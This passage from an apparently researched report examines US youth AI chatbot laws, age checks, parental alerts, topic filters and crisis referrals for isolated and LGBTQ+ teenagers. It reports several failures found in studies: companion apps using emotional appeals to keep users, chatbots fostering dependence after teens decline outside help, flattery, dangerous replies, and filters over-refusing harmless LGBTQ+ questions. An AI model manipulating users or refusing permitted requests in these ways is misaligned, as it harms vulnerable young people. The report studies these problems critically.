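Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from identity documents and face scans to estimates based on behavior. For a 17-year-old, it mainly makes a rule harder to get around. The extra burden falls on people aged 18 to 24, who may use the full product but must show that they are old enough. In New York, companies have to withhold the 12 features from each user until they determine that the user is not a minor. A 19-year-old who can't or won't pass a check will therefore get the children's version there, and would get no companion at all under the GUARD Act.

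California's approach requires less of users. A company can rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or it can skip age assurance and give everyone the protections meant for children.

Missing documents are the most obvious obstacle. The GUARD Act would accept evidence including official identification, a bank or credit card account, or a phone or app store account tied to an identity document. A young man who left home without his birth certificate may have none of these. The bill also allows any other "commercially reasonable" method, so he might pass the check with a face scan if the company offers one.

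New York requires companies to offer more than one age-check method. LaCasse writes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one of them must not rely on government identification. The legal text is a little weaker, because a company can also comply by offering a method that uses official identification but keeps the user anonymous to the company. That would help someone who fears being identified, but not someone who has no official identification.

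Fear of exposure could deter people who have valid documents. A young transgender woman whose license shows her old name would reveal that she is transgender by uploading it, perhaps to the same company that stores her private conversations. New York requires companies to delete age data immediately after a check unless the law requires them to keep it, and the GUARD Act would forbid them to share it. But one man in the Queer in AI survey hid his gender and orientation from chatbots because he feared government tracking, so he is unlikely to trust these protections enough to upload his license.

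Face scans can estimate age without documents, but they make mistakes. Suppose a program's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If a company admits everyone who appears to be at least 18, it lets in a quarter of 16-year-olds and turns away 37% of 19-year-olds. If it raises the cutoff to 21, it lets in only 5% of 16-year-olds but turns away 75% of 19-year-olds, who then need another way to prove their age. The company faces a large fine for each minor it admits and no fine for an adult it turns away, so it has reason to choose the higher cutoff.

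These mistakes do not affect everyone equally. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation programs in 2024 and found that accuracy depended on a person's sex, age and region of birth, among other things. Other claims about unequal burdens are still untested, because neither New York's law nor the GUARD Act is in force. Nobody can yet count the young adults who will fail an age check under them or stay away from AI companions because they fear one.

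Thorn's findings on children who lied about their age show that weak checks are easy to get around. Stronger checks should stop many of these children. Those who still get through may often have help, such as an older brother who scans his face for them or shares his login. If so, isolated teenagers would be less able to evade a ban than popular ones, though no study seems to have tested this.

### When only a parent can change the settings

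SB 1119 lets parents link their account to their child's and loosen the limits on time, memory and notifications. The New York law and the GUARD Act do not give parents this power. If no parent links an account, the limits stay as they are.

A boy with a sympathetic mother can ask her for an extra hour, but one whose father mocks him for being weak would first have to tell his father that he confides in a chatbot. Linking their accounts could also allow the company to alert the father in a crisis. A teenager in foster care would need to work out which adult counts as a legal guardian. Emancipated minors are legally independent of their parents, and under the law those parents do not count as parents for this purpose. Read literally, this means nobody can lift the limits for an emancipated 17-year-old.

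No one has measured how often teenagers would be unable to get parental permission. RAND found that most young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice told no one about it, and Surgo found that many had unsupportive caregivers. Neither finding shows that the parents would have refused permission, and some would have agreed if their children had asked.

The fixed limits may also protect the teenagers who can't change them. An isolated teenager may have nobody to interrupt a long conversation, and a two-hour limit would end it. The same limit could cut someone off at midnight when the chatbot is the only thing keeping them calm. It is unclear which happens more often because the surveys have not collected enough detail on how isolated teenagers use their time with chatbots.

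### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat before any US law required it to. It announced the ban in October 2025 and limited them to two hours of chat a day until the ban took effect in late November. They could still use its characters to make stories and videos.

Even some of Character.AI's opponents were uneasy about how quickly it acted. Meetali Jain, director of Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing AI companies, said the company had not addressed the possible psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent.

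The ban was a rare chance to learn what happens when teenagers lose an AI companion, because many had to stop at about the same time for a reason unconnected with their own lives. Usually, those who stop using an app differ from those who carry on, because they have found new friends or grown bored. Researchers could have compared 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it, asking both groups about loneliness, sleep, friends and other chatbots before and after November. No such comparison seems to have appeared, so how most of these teenagers fared is unknown.

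The best available clues to a ban's effects are the Reddit posts that the Drexel researchers studied. Some teenagers wrote that new restrictions on the platform had led them to cut back or quit, so a ban may have helped others who had been unable to do so alone.

In other posts, one user described having a panic attack when a site was unavailable, and another said they had found no reason to keep going until they discovered Character.AI. Users like these would lose a great deal if a ban suddenly shut them out. But these writers were probably more attached than most users, and teenagers who simply switched to another app are the least likely to have written about it.

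The ban's effect on teenagers' safety depends heavily on which app they use next. PolyBuzz and Talkie answered goodbyes with emotional appeals more than twice as often as Character.AI, so a teenager who switched to either might find it even harder to log off. ChatGPT would probably be safer in a crisis, since it did much better in the test by Liao and colleagues. The ban could therefore have made some teenagers safer and others less safe, even if none of them turned to a person instead.

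Users can move to another service, and one took the same character through four, but a copy may not feel like the same companion. A gradual closure, with time to save old conversations and say goodbye, would probably have been kinder than a fixed date a few weeks away, but it would have left minors longer on a product the company had decided was unsuitable for them.

### The arguments over restriction

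Supporters of restrictions point above all to the children who have died. Some of the bereaved parents watched the committee vote on the GUARD Act. SB 1119 is also known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. In a statement from the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the law, Raine's parents say that companies released companions to children with far too little protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly, also cited the case before the Assembly's unanimous vote.

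These deaths do not show how often chatbots harm teenagers, but supporters can also cite tests in which researchers posing as troubled teenagers repeatedly received dangerous replies. Companies have also had time to fix their products voluntarily, yet more than a year after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, the companion apps tested by Liao and colleagues still rarely pointed users with suicidal thoughts to crisis help. Self-regulation has worked much better at some companies than at others, and a law can apply to those that have done the least.

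Supporters can also argue that teenagers would not lose much, because companions made little or no difference to loneliness in trials lasting two to four weeks. But those trials did not focus on isolated teenagers, so they can't show how much a companion matters to a 15-year-old with nobody to talk to.

Critics object most strongly to the GUARD Act. ITIF describes it as a ban that would keep children off chatbots entirely, violate free speech and cut parents out of the decision. The bill does cut parents out, since it has no route for parental permission. But the committee's text bars minors only from AI companions, so ITIF exaggerates when it says children would be kept off chatbots entirely. That claim becomes more plausible if the phrase "emotional disclosures" brings general-purpose chatbots under the ban. Civil liberties and privacy groups have also called the bill's language too broad,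 according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

ITIF argues that many companions can benefit minors by acting as therapists, tutors or coaches. The evidence for AI therapists is poor, as the results of Character.AI's "Therapist" character show. The evidence for coaching is better, but it comes from Noora, a narrow tool that corrects autistic users' replies. A law could allow tools like Noora and still ban AI boyfriends.

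The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a related argument against another California law, which restricts addictive social media features for under-16s. The EFF thinks the law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences," according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). This argument only partly applies to AI companions. The LGBTQ+ teens whom Will Liem works with value social media because it shows them other people like themselves, which a companion can't do. A companion can answer a question that a teenager is afraid to ask in public, but so can a general-purpose chatbot with fewer features.

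The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, objected to an earlier version of the New York bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It argued that the bill's definition included tutoring, reading and accessibility tools, and that lower-income students would lose most. Pew found that poorer students do depend more on chatbots for schoolwork. But the signed law still allows homework help, and its memory limit covers only health and personal matters. Poorer students would more likely lose access because a company decided that serving minors in New York was not worth the risk.

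Many of those involved have something to gain. ITIF has received funding from technology companies. OpenAI supports SB 1119, which would let it keep its teenage users, and it can pay for audits more easily than a startup can. Common Sense Media has campaigned for a ban on companions for minors, and its founder called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country." The group's fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), names the state attorney general, whose office will enforce the law, as a partner in writing the bill. Hochul signed it during her reelection campaign, and Bores was running for Congress. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but hardly anyone in the debate represents teenagers without a supportive adult.

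### When a ban would leave a user better off

The disagreement partly comes down to a calculation. A ban prevents the harm a companion would have done. It also takes away the companion's benefit, except for the part that the user then gets from other people:

net gain = harm avoided − benefit lost × (1 − share replaced by human support)

The numbers in this example are invented. They assume that a companion does the average user 0.10 of harm and 0.15 of good on some scale of well-being. After losing access, a teenager with friends and a kind aunt might get 60% of the lost benefit from them, while an isolated teenager might get only 10% from other people. In the last row, isolated users are also assumed to suffer more harm from the companion.

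| User | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Share replaced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 0.10 | 0.15 | 60% | +0.04 |
| Isolated | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10% | −0.035 |
| Isolated and more easily harmed | 0.15 | 0.15 | 10% | +0.015 |

A ban helps well-supported teenagers because other people replace most of what it takes away, but it hurts isolated teenagers unless the companion was doing them enough extra harm to outweigh its benefit. If the harm is 0.10 and the benefit is 0.15, a ban helps only users who can replace more than a third of the benefit.

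An average can hide this. If 90 of 100 users are well supported and 10 are isolated as the second row describes, the total gain is 3.6 − 0.35 = 3.25. A study of all 100 would find that the ban worked, even though the ban left every isolated user worse off.

None of these quantities is known for teenagers. Lawsuits and simulated conversations show that serious harm is possible, but not how much the average user suffers. It is also unclear whether isolated users suffer more, since Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of flattery found no such difference among adults. The benefit is equally uncertain, because the relief adults feel after 15 minutes may be gone by the next day.

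The share of lost support that users would replace is probably the hardest to estimate. In Surgo's survey, most people who used AI for their mental health had no one they trusted to confide in, which suggests that many would replace very little. But RAND's results suggest that many users have some human help.

The share could even exceed 100%. In the University of British Columbia trial, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot did. An isolated teenager who lost an AI companion but found a person like that to text would be better off on both counts. But neither the New York law nor the GUARD Act provides for counselors, peer groups or any other human support.

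A ban on features removes only part of the harm and part of the benefit. If it removed 70% of the harm and 30% of the benefit, the isolated user in the second row would gain about 0.03 instead of losing 0.035. If it removed 70% of both, that user would lose about 0.02.

Some of the features that do harm also seem to be the ones that comfort people. In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a formal, unemotional assistant relieved adults' loneliness only about a quarter as much as a caring companion did. A rule that removed all warmth might therefore remove most of the immediate relief. New York's law does not go that far. It would probably allow a chatbot to say "That sounds exhausting" but not "I'm worried about you," which suggests that the chatbot has emotions. A lonely teenager might find the first reply nearly as comforting as the second, but no experiment has yet compared them.

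## Topic filters, parental alerts and crisis referrals

Where minors may still use a chatbot, they usually do so with safeguards built into the product. Three of these matter especially to young people with little support at home:

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does | Whom it should protect | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Text that looks sexual, hateful or related to self-harm | Blocks a message or reply | Anyone who might see harmful content | Blocks a harmless question about being gay |
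| Parental alert | Signs of danger, or topics that worry parents | Notifies a parent | Teenagers whose parents would help | Reveals a secret to a hostile parent |
| Crisis referral | Signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or abuse | Gives a hotline number or suggests telling an adult | Teenagers who need more than a chatbot | Ends the conversation, or points to unsuitable help |

### How a filter mistakes identity for sex

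Many chatbots use a classifier, a program that scores messages and replies for categories such as sex, hate and self-harm. If a score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text and the user gets a refusal. Some teenagers would welcome such filters. One complained on Reddit that every sweet romance they started with a chatbot soon turned sexual, according to *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026).

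Developers train classifiers on labeled examples, many of them from the internet, where words such as "gay" often appear in insults or pornography. The classifier may then treat the word itself as a warning sign. This leads to over-refusal, in which a chatbot refuses a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one.

Suppose a simple filter adds up points for each word and blocks any message that reaches 60. A boy asks how he can tell whether a girl wants him to kiss her. "Kiss" scores 35 and the rest of the message 5, so the question gets through with 40 points, and the chatbot suggests that he ask her. A girl sends the same question but starts with "I'm a lesbian," which adds 30 points. Her message scores 70, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss sexual content. Raising the threshold to 75 would let her question through, but also an explicit message that scores 72. It would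 be better to train the filter on many harmless sentences containing "lesbian," until the word adds nothing to the score.

Some real filters wrongly flag harmless text about particular groups. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation systems on more than 560,000 texts. For each group, they divided the rate at which a system wrongly flagged harmless text about that group by its rate for all harmless text. A result of 2 means that the system wrongly flagged harmless text about the group at twice its overall rate.

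In one set of test sentences that differed only in the identity word, OpenAI's system wrongly flagged those with LGBT terms 3.59 times as often as usual and those with words for straight people 1.83 times as often. For most other groups the ratio was at or near zero, probably because OpenAI had trained the system on similar sentences. Anthropic's system and Meta's Llama Guard wrongly flagged the LGBT sentences slightly less often than usual, so the bias is avoidable.

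With a ratio that high, even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can be frustrating. If it wrongly blocked 3% of all harmless messages, it would block about 11% of those with an LGBT term. Someone who sent ten such messages would have a 68% chance of at least one refusal, compared with 26% for ten average messages. On longer texts, such as film and television plots, Proebsting and colleagues found no consistent difference between LGBT and straight content. The short messages teenagers type may be more at risk.

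Filters that rely on identity words also let real abuse through. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services. It found them too strict with neutral descriptions and replies to hate speech, but too lenient with coded insults that name no group, especially those aimed at LGBTQ+ and disabled people. A filter might therefore block a victim's account of homophobic bullying but miss the bully's own messages if they avoid the word "gay".

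Filters can also mistake reclaimed slurs for abuse. Dorn (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, used 109 sentence templates containing non-insulting uses of LGBTQ+ slurs and found that language models tended to flag gender-queer authors' own words as harmful. A teenager who uses a reclaimed slur with pride could therefore get a hate speech warning.

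When a chatbot refuses to discuss a topic, young people may not be able to discuss it on social media either. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a hypothetical filter for sexually explicit images. They feared it would link queerness with sex, remove harmless posts and isolate people whose main community is online.

### The missing test on teen accounts

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether chatbots on teen accounts refuse harmless questions from LGBTQ+ users more often than from others. Child-safety tests mostly check whether chatbots answer requests they shouldn't. *CAREBench* (2026) contains only requests that a chatbot should decline or redirect, so it can't show whether a chatbot also refuses harmless ones.

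*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test of 18 chatbots, using 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. The test penalized both harmful answers and failures to offer help. Chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria under ordinary instructions and 24.9% when their instructions gave the user's age and told them to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. But the study does not compare refusals by sexual orientation, race or disability, so it can't show whether such instructions make a chatbot more reluctant to answer a gay teenager's questions.

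Researchers could run the missing test fairly simply by asking the same harmless questions from teen and adult accounts, with and without a statement of the user's identity, and counting the refusals. Callihoo and colleagues varied identity in this way but studied the quality of the advice and did not compare teen accounts with adult ones.

Researchers would need to test the apps and websites that teenagers use. Lipphardt (2026) found that chatbots' web versions consistently moderate more strictly than the interfaces sold to software developers, which researchers often use because they are easier to automate. A test through a developer interface could miss refusals that teenagers get.

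### What parents can see

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours and turn off features such as memory and voice, but can't read the conversations. If the software detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may notify the parent. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes another OpenAI feature, Trusted Contact, which lets users choose the adult whom the company will notify.

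In March 2025, Character.AI launched a weekly report for parents that showed how long a teenager spent on the site and which characters they talked to most, but not the content of conversations. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block AI characters and see the topics their children discussed with its AI. In January 2026, it decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

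A report to parents can out a teenager, revealing their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent, even if it contains no messages. A parent who saw Character.AI's "closeted transgender therapist" at the top of a weekly report could guess why their child was using it without reading the chats. An alert that mentions only a risk of self-harm is safer but can have the same result. If a girl is suicidal because her girlfriend has left her, her father will want to know what is wrong, and she will have to lie or come out to him while she is in crisis.

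### When parents should get an alert

Parents and experts disagree about how to judge young people's conversations with AI companions. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), eight parents and 13 child development experts read Character.AI conversations that young people aged 13 to 21 had donated. The parents considered it a risk if a character promoted values that conflicted with their family's beliefs about sexual identity, sexual behavior or politics. The experts cared more about whether the conversation helped a young person learn social skills and think for themselves.

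Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as suicide. One wanted to know about "even the most minor conversation." Most experts would involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated mentions of self-harm. One expert argued that no young person would willingly use a service that recorded everything for their parents.

Yu and colleagues suggest letting each family adjust the safeguards to its own values while respecting the young person's autonomy. This could work for swearing or violent stories. But it is dangerous if a parent who disapproves of homosexuality can set an alert for the subject, because the alert would flag exactly what the teenager is hiding. One expert proposed that the chatbot ask, "What does your family think?" The answer could help it avoid advice that would be unsafe in that home, as long as the answer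 stays out of the parent's report.

Parents may also ask for the wrong alerts because they see only part of what their children do. Berkane and colleagues compared 1,489 posts from Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from forums for parents. Sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content came up as a risk in 47% of the parents' posts and 6% of the teenagers'. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 5% of the parents' posts and 27% of the teenagers'. The researchers think much of the gap comes from what parents can easily notice. Explicit messages stand out in a chat log, and so does late-night use at home, but a chat about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation.

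Parents most often described responding to chatbots by restricting their use (39% of posts) or supervising it (37%), often by reading the logs. Parents tend to post when they have discovered a problem, and some of these posts concerned much younger children, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Still, it suggests that alerts about sexual content would mostly cover something parents already look for. Alerts about distress would give parents more new information, but they would also expose conversations that some teenagers have with a chatbot because no parent is listening.

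Such alerts could save lives. One parent found messages encouraging suicide in a daughter's chat history, and another discovered a companion app only when searching a child's phone after the child had self-harmed. An alert might have brought help sooner in both cases. LGBTQ+ teenagers may benefit most from alerts because many of them attempt suicide. *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by The Trevor Project, a US suicide-prevention nonprofit, which found that one in ten LGBTQ+ young people had attempted suicide in the past year. But these teenagers are also the most at risk of harm from an alert if it goes to a parent who rejects them.

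Fear of an alert may also keep teenagers silent. Mock and colleagues cite earlier research in which adolescents often feared that telling a health professional about a problem would lead to a call to their parents. Suppose 100 suicidal teenagers would confide in a chatbot that never alerts anyone, but 30 of them would stop if it began sending alerts. Those 30 lose a place to talk. The software detects the danger in 80% of the other 70 and sends 56 alerts. Suppose 46 of these teenagers then get help from their parents that they might not have had otherwise, while the parents of the other 10 make things worse. The 30 who stop confiding and the 10 who are worse off would probably include a large share of the LGBTQ+ teenagers with hostile parents.

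Nobody has measured these numbers for teenagers who use chatbots, but the case for crisis alerts is still much stronger than the case for topic alerts. Death is irreversible, so a company that knows a teenager is about to attempt suicide has a strong reason to tell someone, even at the risk of outing them, but it has no such reason to tell a parent that a child asked what "bisexual" means.

Sending alerts to someone other than a parent can reduce the danger further. A teenager with a hostile father could pick an aunt or a school counselor, and wouldn't have to stay silent to keep an alert from reaching him. However, some teenagers have no adult to name, and the person who set up the controls may be the one harming them, as Cha and colleagues point out. For them, a trained crisis worker would be a better recipient than a parent. The chatbot could also warn teenagers before it sends an alert,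 unless the delay would put them in more danger.

### How a referral can end a disclosure

A referral seems safer than an alert because the teenager decides whether to act on it, but it can end the conversation in which a teenager has finally told someone what is wrong. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 US practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from young people in trouble, with two real chatbot replies to each message.

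The practitioners objected to replies that simply refused to help. One described a student who has heard all their life that they have nobody to lean on. If that student asks for support and is turned away, they will take the refusal as confirmation that asking is pointless. Yu and colleagues' participants also disliked blunt refusals, partly because a frustrated teenager might look for the same content elsewhere. They preferred a "soft stop," in which the chatbot changes direction without ending the conversation.

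Adding a hotline number to a refusal may not help much. In one of the invented messages, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A practitioner thought a child in this position would never call a sexual assault hotline, because the name implies violence and the child doesn't see the relationship as violent. Another warned that children may pull away when a chatbot uses words such as "abuse" or "neglect," even if the words are accurate.

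One practitioner thought that telling children that school staff must report abuse would frighten many of them into silence. But a girl who doesn't know about this duty may confide in a teacher, expecting secrecy, and feel betrayed when the authorities call. The practitioners were not always clear whether a chatbot should leave this information out or put it more gently. A chatbot could explain what usually happens after a report, so that the child can decide whom to tell.

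Practitioners preferred replies that acknowledged the young person's pain, asked a question before giving advice and put the most useful option first. If a boy writes that he can't go home tonight, a chatbot could say that this sounds frightening, ask whether he is safe right now, and then ask whether there is an adult he trusts. It should still give anyone in immediate danger an emergency number at once.

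When a chatbot suggested that a child talk to their mother, one practitioner thought this could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. The study also used single replies and did not ask young people for their views. It offers better evidence about why a referral might fail than about how often referrals fail.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models with questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. When the questions gave no sign that a child was asking, 83.8% of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Of 65 replies to children whose parent or another relative might be harming them, about a quarter suggested turning to an unsuitable parent or relative, and only 31% clearly recommended an adult who was not involved. Teenagers write differently from younger children, and many of the models were small, but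 a 15-year-old with a violent father could get the same bad advice.

Many teenagers will turn down a chatbot's first suggestion of outside help, so even a good suggestion may not be enough. In the tests by Mock and colleagues, more than 90% of the chatbots were more likely to encourage emotional dependence after the simulated teenager declined outside help, which put them in the place of the people they had just recommended. A chatbot would do better to ask why the teenager declined and offer another option, such as texting a crisis line instead of calling.

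### Whether the help suits the person

A referral also has to lead to help that the teenager can use. A phone number is little use to a deaf teenager or to an autistic one who can't speak when upset. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention lists text options in English and Spanish, as well as phone calls, on the website that carries its statement about the national 988 crisis line (Gebbia, 2026, *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support*). No study seems to have checked whether chatbots offer disabled teenagers the right option.

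Disabled teenagers may also get crisis referrals they don't need. Proebsting and colleagues found that moderation systems were more likely to flag harmless text as self-harm when it was about disability. A girl who writes that her illness makes her body hurt might get a suicide hotline number when she wanted advice on catching up with schoolwork. If this happens often, she may ignore the number when she does need it.

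When Arif and colleagues translated their questions, replies in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in English, Mandarin or Hindi, while Hindi did not differ significantly from English. Some of the stronger models did at least as well in other languages as in English, so a teenager's safety may depend on which chatbot they use. They did not check whether the services that chatbots recommended had anyone who spoke the child's language.

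For LGBTQ+ young people in the United States, the right crisis referral has changed twice since mid-2025. The 988 line had a special service for them from March 2023, but the Trump administration ended it in July 2025, when use was rising, according to KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026). Callers pressed 3 to reach counselors trained in LGBTQ+ young people's needs. The option returned at the end of September 2026, after lawmakers and advocacy groups pressured the Department of Health and Human Services to spend $33.1 million that Congress had set aside, according to NJTODAY.NEWS.

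The Trevor Project, which piloted the option, is no longer part of the new service, according to Wise (2026), in *LGBTQ+ Youth Crisis Line Is Coming Back Without Trevor Project*. When a magazine asked what transgender and nonbinary callers could expect, the department's response cited "gender ideology extremism," as reported in The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026). A transgender teenager who reads that response may not want to call, though it doesn't show that counselors treat transgender callers badly. A chatbot could mention both the new service and The Trevor Project's own crisis line and let the teenager choose.

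Chatbots also need current information to make such referrals. While 988's "press 3" option was closed, a chatbot relying on older training data could still have referred a gay teenager to it. A chatbot with information about the closure but not the reopening may now leave the option out.

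## What young people ask for when they help design the systems

User-centered research tries to learn what people need from a product before its developers settle the design. Researchers may interview people individually or consult a youth advisory group, a standing panel whose members comment on several projects. In joint design, participants sketch screens, write sample replies or help choose the data. In joint analysis, researchers show participants early findings and ask how they interpret them. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) note in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* that developers often involve users only in the final stages, when little can still change.

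### What a small group can show

*Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (Liem, Casline and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 LGBTQ+ teens helped improve Roo, a chatbot run by the US reproductive health nonprofit Planned Parenthood. Roo picks from answers that staff have written, so it is much simpler than ChatGPT. The teens tried it and discussed it for a week on a private Discord server. They noticed that it had no ready-made buttons for questions about sexual assault or miscarriage, so users had to find the words themselves. One teen wanted statistics and would have preferred no answer to being told that "everybody is different."

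Asking teens to rate Roo out of five would not have revealed these points. Planned Parenthood then added 15 answers on transgender health and more ways to ask for a live educator. Liem and colleagues did not measure whether the new version helped users more.

What participants mention also depends on what researchers ask. The review by Shekarchi and colleagues describes a chatbot for preventing eating disorders that researchers adapted with 15 adolescents, most of them from sexual minorities. The adolescents brought up inclusivity only when prompted. The teens who tested Roo said little about privacy, perhaps because Roo requires no account.

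Such groups can't show how common a view is. If 12 of 15 randomly chosen teens wanted a feature, the share among all teens could be from about 52% to 96%. The Roo group was not randomly chosen, since its members had responded to advertisements or joined a research registry, and none was a cisgender girl.

### Liem's project and the teens who turned against it

Liem's next project, *Reclaiming Power over AI* (Liem, Berry and Macapagal, 2024), proposed that LGBTQ+ teens design their own health assistant on ChatGPT to answer questions about HIV prevention. The teens would first learn how AI had harmed queer people, then agree on moral rules for the tool and test it for failures. The proposal warned against "participation washing," in which an organization consults people superficially and changes little.

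Liem told Groos that he and the teens on his advisory council had planned to choose the data, train the model and build the interface together, before many of the teens turned against AI. The 2024 proposal drew on a framework that lets a community stop a technology that no longer fits its values, so refusal was a legitimate result.

Liem also asked council members to help interpret his findings. One finding was that teens turn to AI because a friend, therapist or parent seems unavailable. One member liked this explanation because it pointed to a lack of health care rather than a love of AI.

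All of Liem's participants wished for a person they could trust and feel safe with, and none wished for an app or any other technology. This is good evidence of what these teens lacked, but weaker evidence against chatbots, because someone can want a trusted adult and still use ChatGPT in the meantime. A group recruited from keen Character.AI users might have wished for both.

Hobbs and colleagues surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ adults. Five held very negative views of AI, and all five appear to have been transgender. The researchers argue that refusing AI is as valid as using it, and that even tools led by LGBTQ+ communities should be optional.

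### The risks young people name

Hopelab's participants were generally more open to AI, partly because Hopelab had sought out some who already used chatbots for support. Those in the related interviews Figueroa described still worried about privacy, bad advice and dependence.

Their examples show that chatbots can give bad advice about everyday matters. One girl who was stressed about a class wanted encouragement, but the chatbot suggested that she might quit it. Others had heard of chatbots recommending severely restrictive calorie limits to people who asked for healthy diet tips. One young man worried that AI companies might cooperate with people who did not share his values.

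Hopelab concludes that adults who only try to limit the risks may drive young people away from chatbots without offering them anyone better to talk to. It wants AI to complement human relationships, and it wants more resources for families, schools and mental health services. It also asks how it affects friends when nobody turns to them for help anymore. A girl who takes her troubles to ChatGPT instead of her best friend spares the friend a burden, but the friend may feel less needed.

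### Race, culture and place

*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in which 13 Asian, Black and Latino people aged 18 to 24 drew storyboards and made paper prototypes. Participants felt that chatbots treated parental pressure, stigma around mental illness and experiences of immigration as the individual problems of a typical young adult. For example, a chatbot that tells the daughter of immigrants to "set boundaries" with her parents may overlook that she translates for them at the doctor's.

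The participants wanted a chatbot to begin by asking about details such as ethnicity and household instead of guessing them. They also wanted it to explain at the start what kinds of mental health support it could provide, but they disagreed about what its role in formal care should be.

Work with other groups is more limited. Shekarchi and colleagues describe interviews with 20 rural LGBTQ+ teens who liked the idea of a chatbot because talking to something that wasn't a person made them less anxious. In another project, Black students in a pre-college summer course saw AI as perpetuating racial violence and proposed design principles based on justice and history.

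Hobbs and colleagues point to Skobot, a robot that the Anishinaabe inventor Danielle Boyer created in 2021 to help Indigenous young people learn their community's language. It plays recordings of native speakers instead of generating speech, so children hear real members of their community. Comparable design work with foster youth or disabled teenagers is hard to find. In the study by Poulsen and colleagues, only one of the 19 participants who gave personal details reported being neurodivergent, and only one reported a chronic illness.

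### What the requests would cost

**Control over memory.** In Australian workshops run by Shekarchi and colleagues, 16 LGBTQ+ adults aged 22 to 32 wanted to update a tool's record of their gender and sexuality, choose what it stored, and withdraw information if their circumstances changed. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users of AI companions inspect, correct or transfer what the system has stored, and pause or end the relationship.

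Deleting what a user has told a chatbot can make its advice less safe, and New York's limit on memory could have this effect. But keeping the information leaves a company with a sensitive record. The young adults in Jeon and colleagues' workshop wanted to disclose more about themselves but rarely discussed how this would affect their privacy. A chatbot could delete such details after each conversation, but the user would have to explain everything again the next time.

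**Honest disagreement.** Many of Figueroa's interviewees wanted shorter replies and more challenge. Kale, writing for Hopelab, wants someone to acknowledge that her feelings are real before trying to fix anything. A chatbot could respond to the feeling first and then disagree. But most adults in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' tests preferred the flattering chatbot, so a company that makes its chatbot more honest may lose users to competitors that don't. Disagreement can also do harm when the chatbot is wrong, for instance if a girl describes abuse by her father and the chatbot defends him.

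Some interviewees wanted chatbots to sound more human, like a friend texting. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) treats human-likeness as something designers can adjust to reduce risk, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend less of it. A chatbot that used everyday language but didn't claim to have feelings or a life outside the chat would meet part of the request, though some users would probably still find it cold.

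One team designed a text-message program called Flourish (unrelated to the wellness app) with 33 LGBTQ+ teens who had been victimized online and had a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior. According to Shekarchi and colleagues, the team took steps at every stage to avoid outing participants to their parents. By contrast, the developers of a proposed chatbot for LGBTQ+ youth in India consulted no users, and their design would alert parents, guardians or close friends when it detected high stress.

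In another study in the review, LGBTQ+ and racial minority adolescents who had been through suicidal crises endorsed the researchers' safety procedures and suggested ways to personalize them. Alerts still conflict with privacy when a teenager in danger wants nobody to know, not even a contact they chose.

**Notice before a service changes.** A girl told Figueroa she did not want to become attached to a chatbot because she would be "out of luck" if the servers shut down. Advance notice, like a gradual closure at Character.AI, would be kinder to users but would keep them longer on a product that may be unsafe. Moving a companion to another service would also give a second company users' secrets.

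Some of Figueroa's interviewees wanted age-based rules, though one 16-year-old boy opposed a complete ban because it would also remove the benefits. Others wanted AI to appear only where they had asked for it. A company could easily provide an off switch, but people would then use its product less.

### Whether a chatbot can lead users to people

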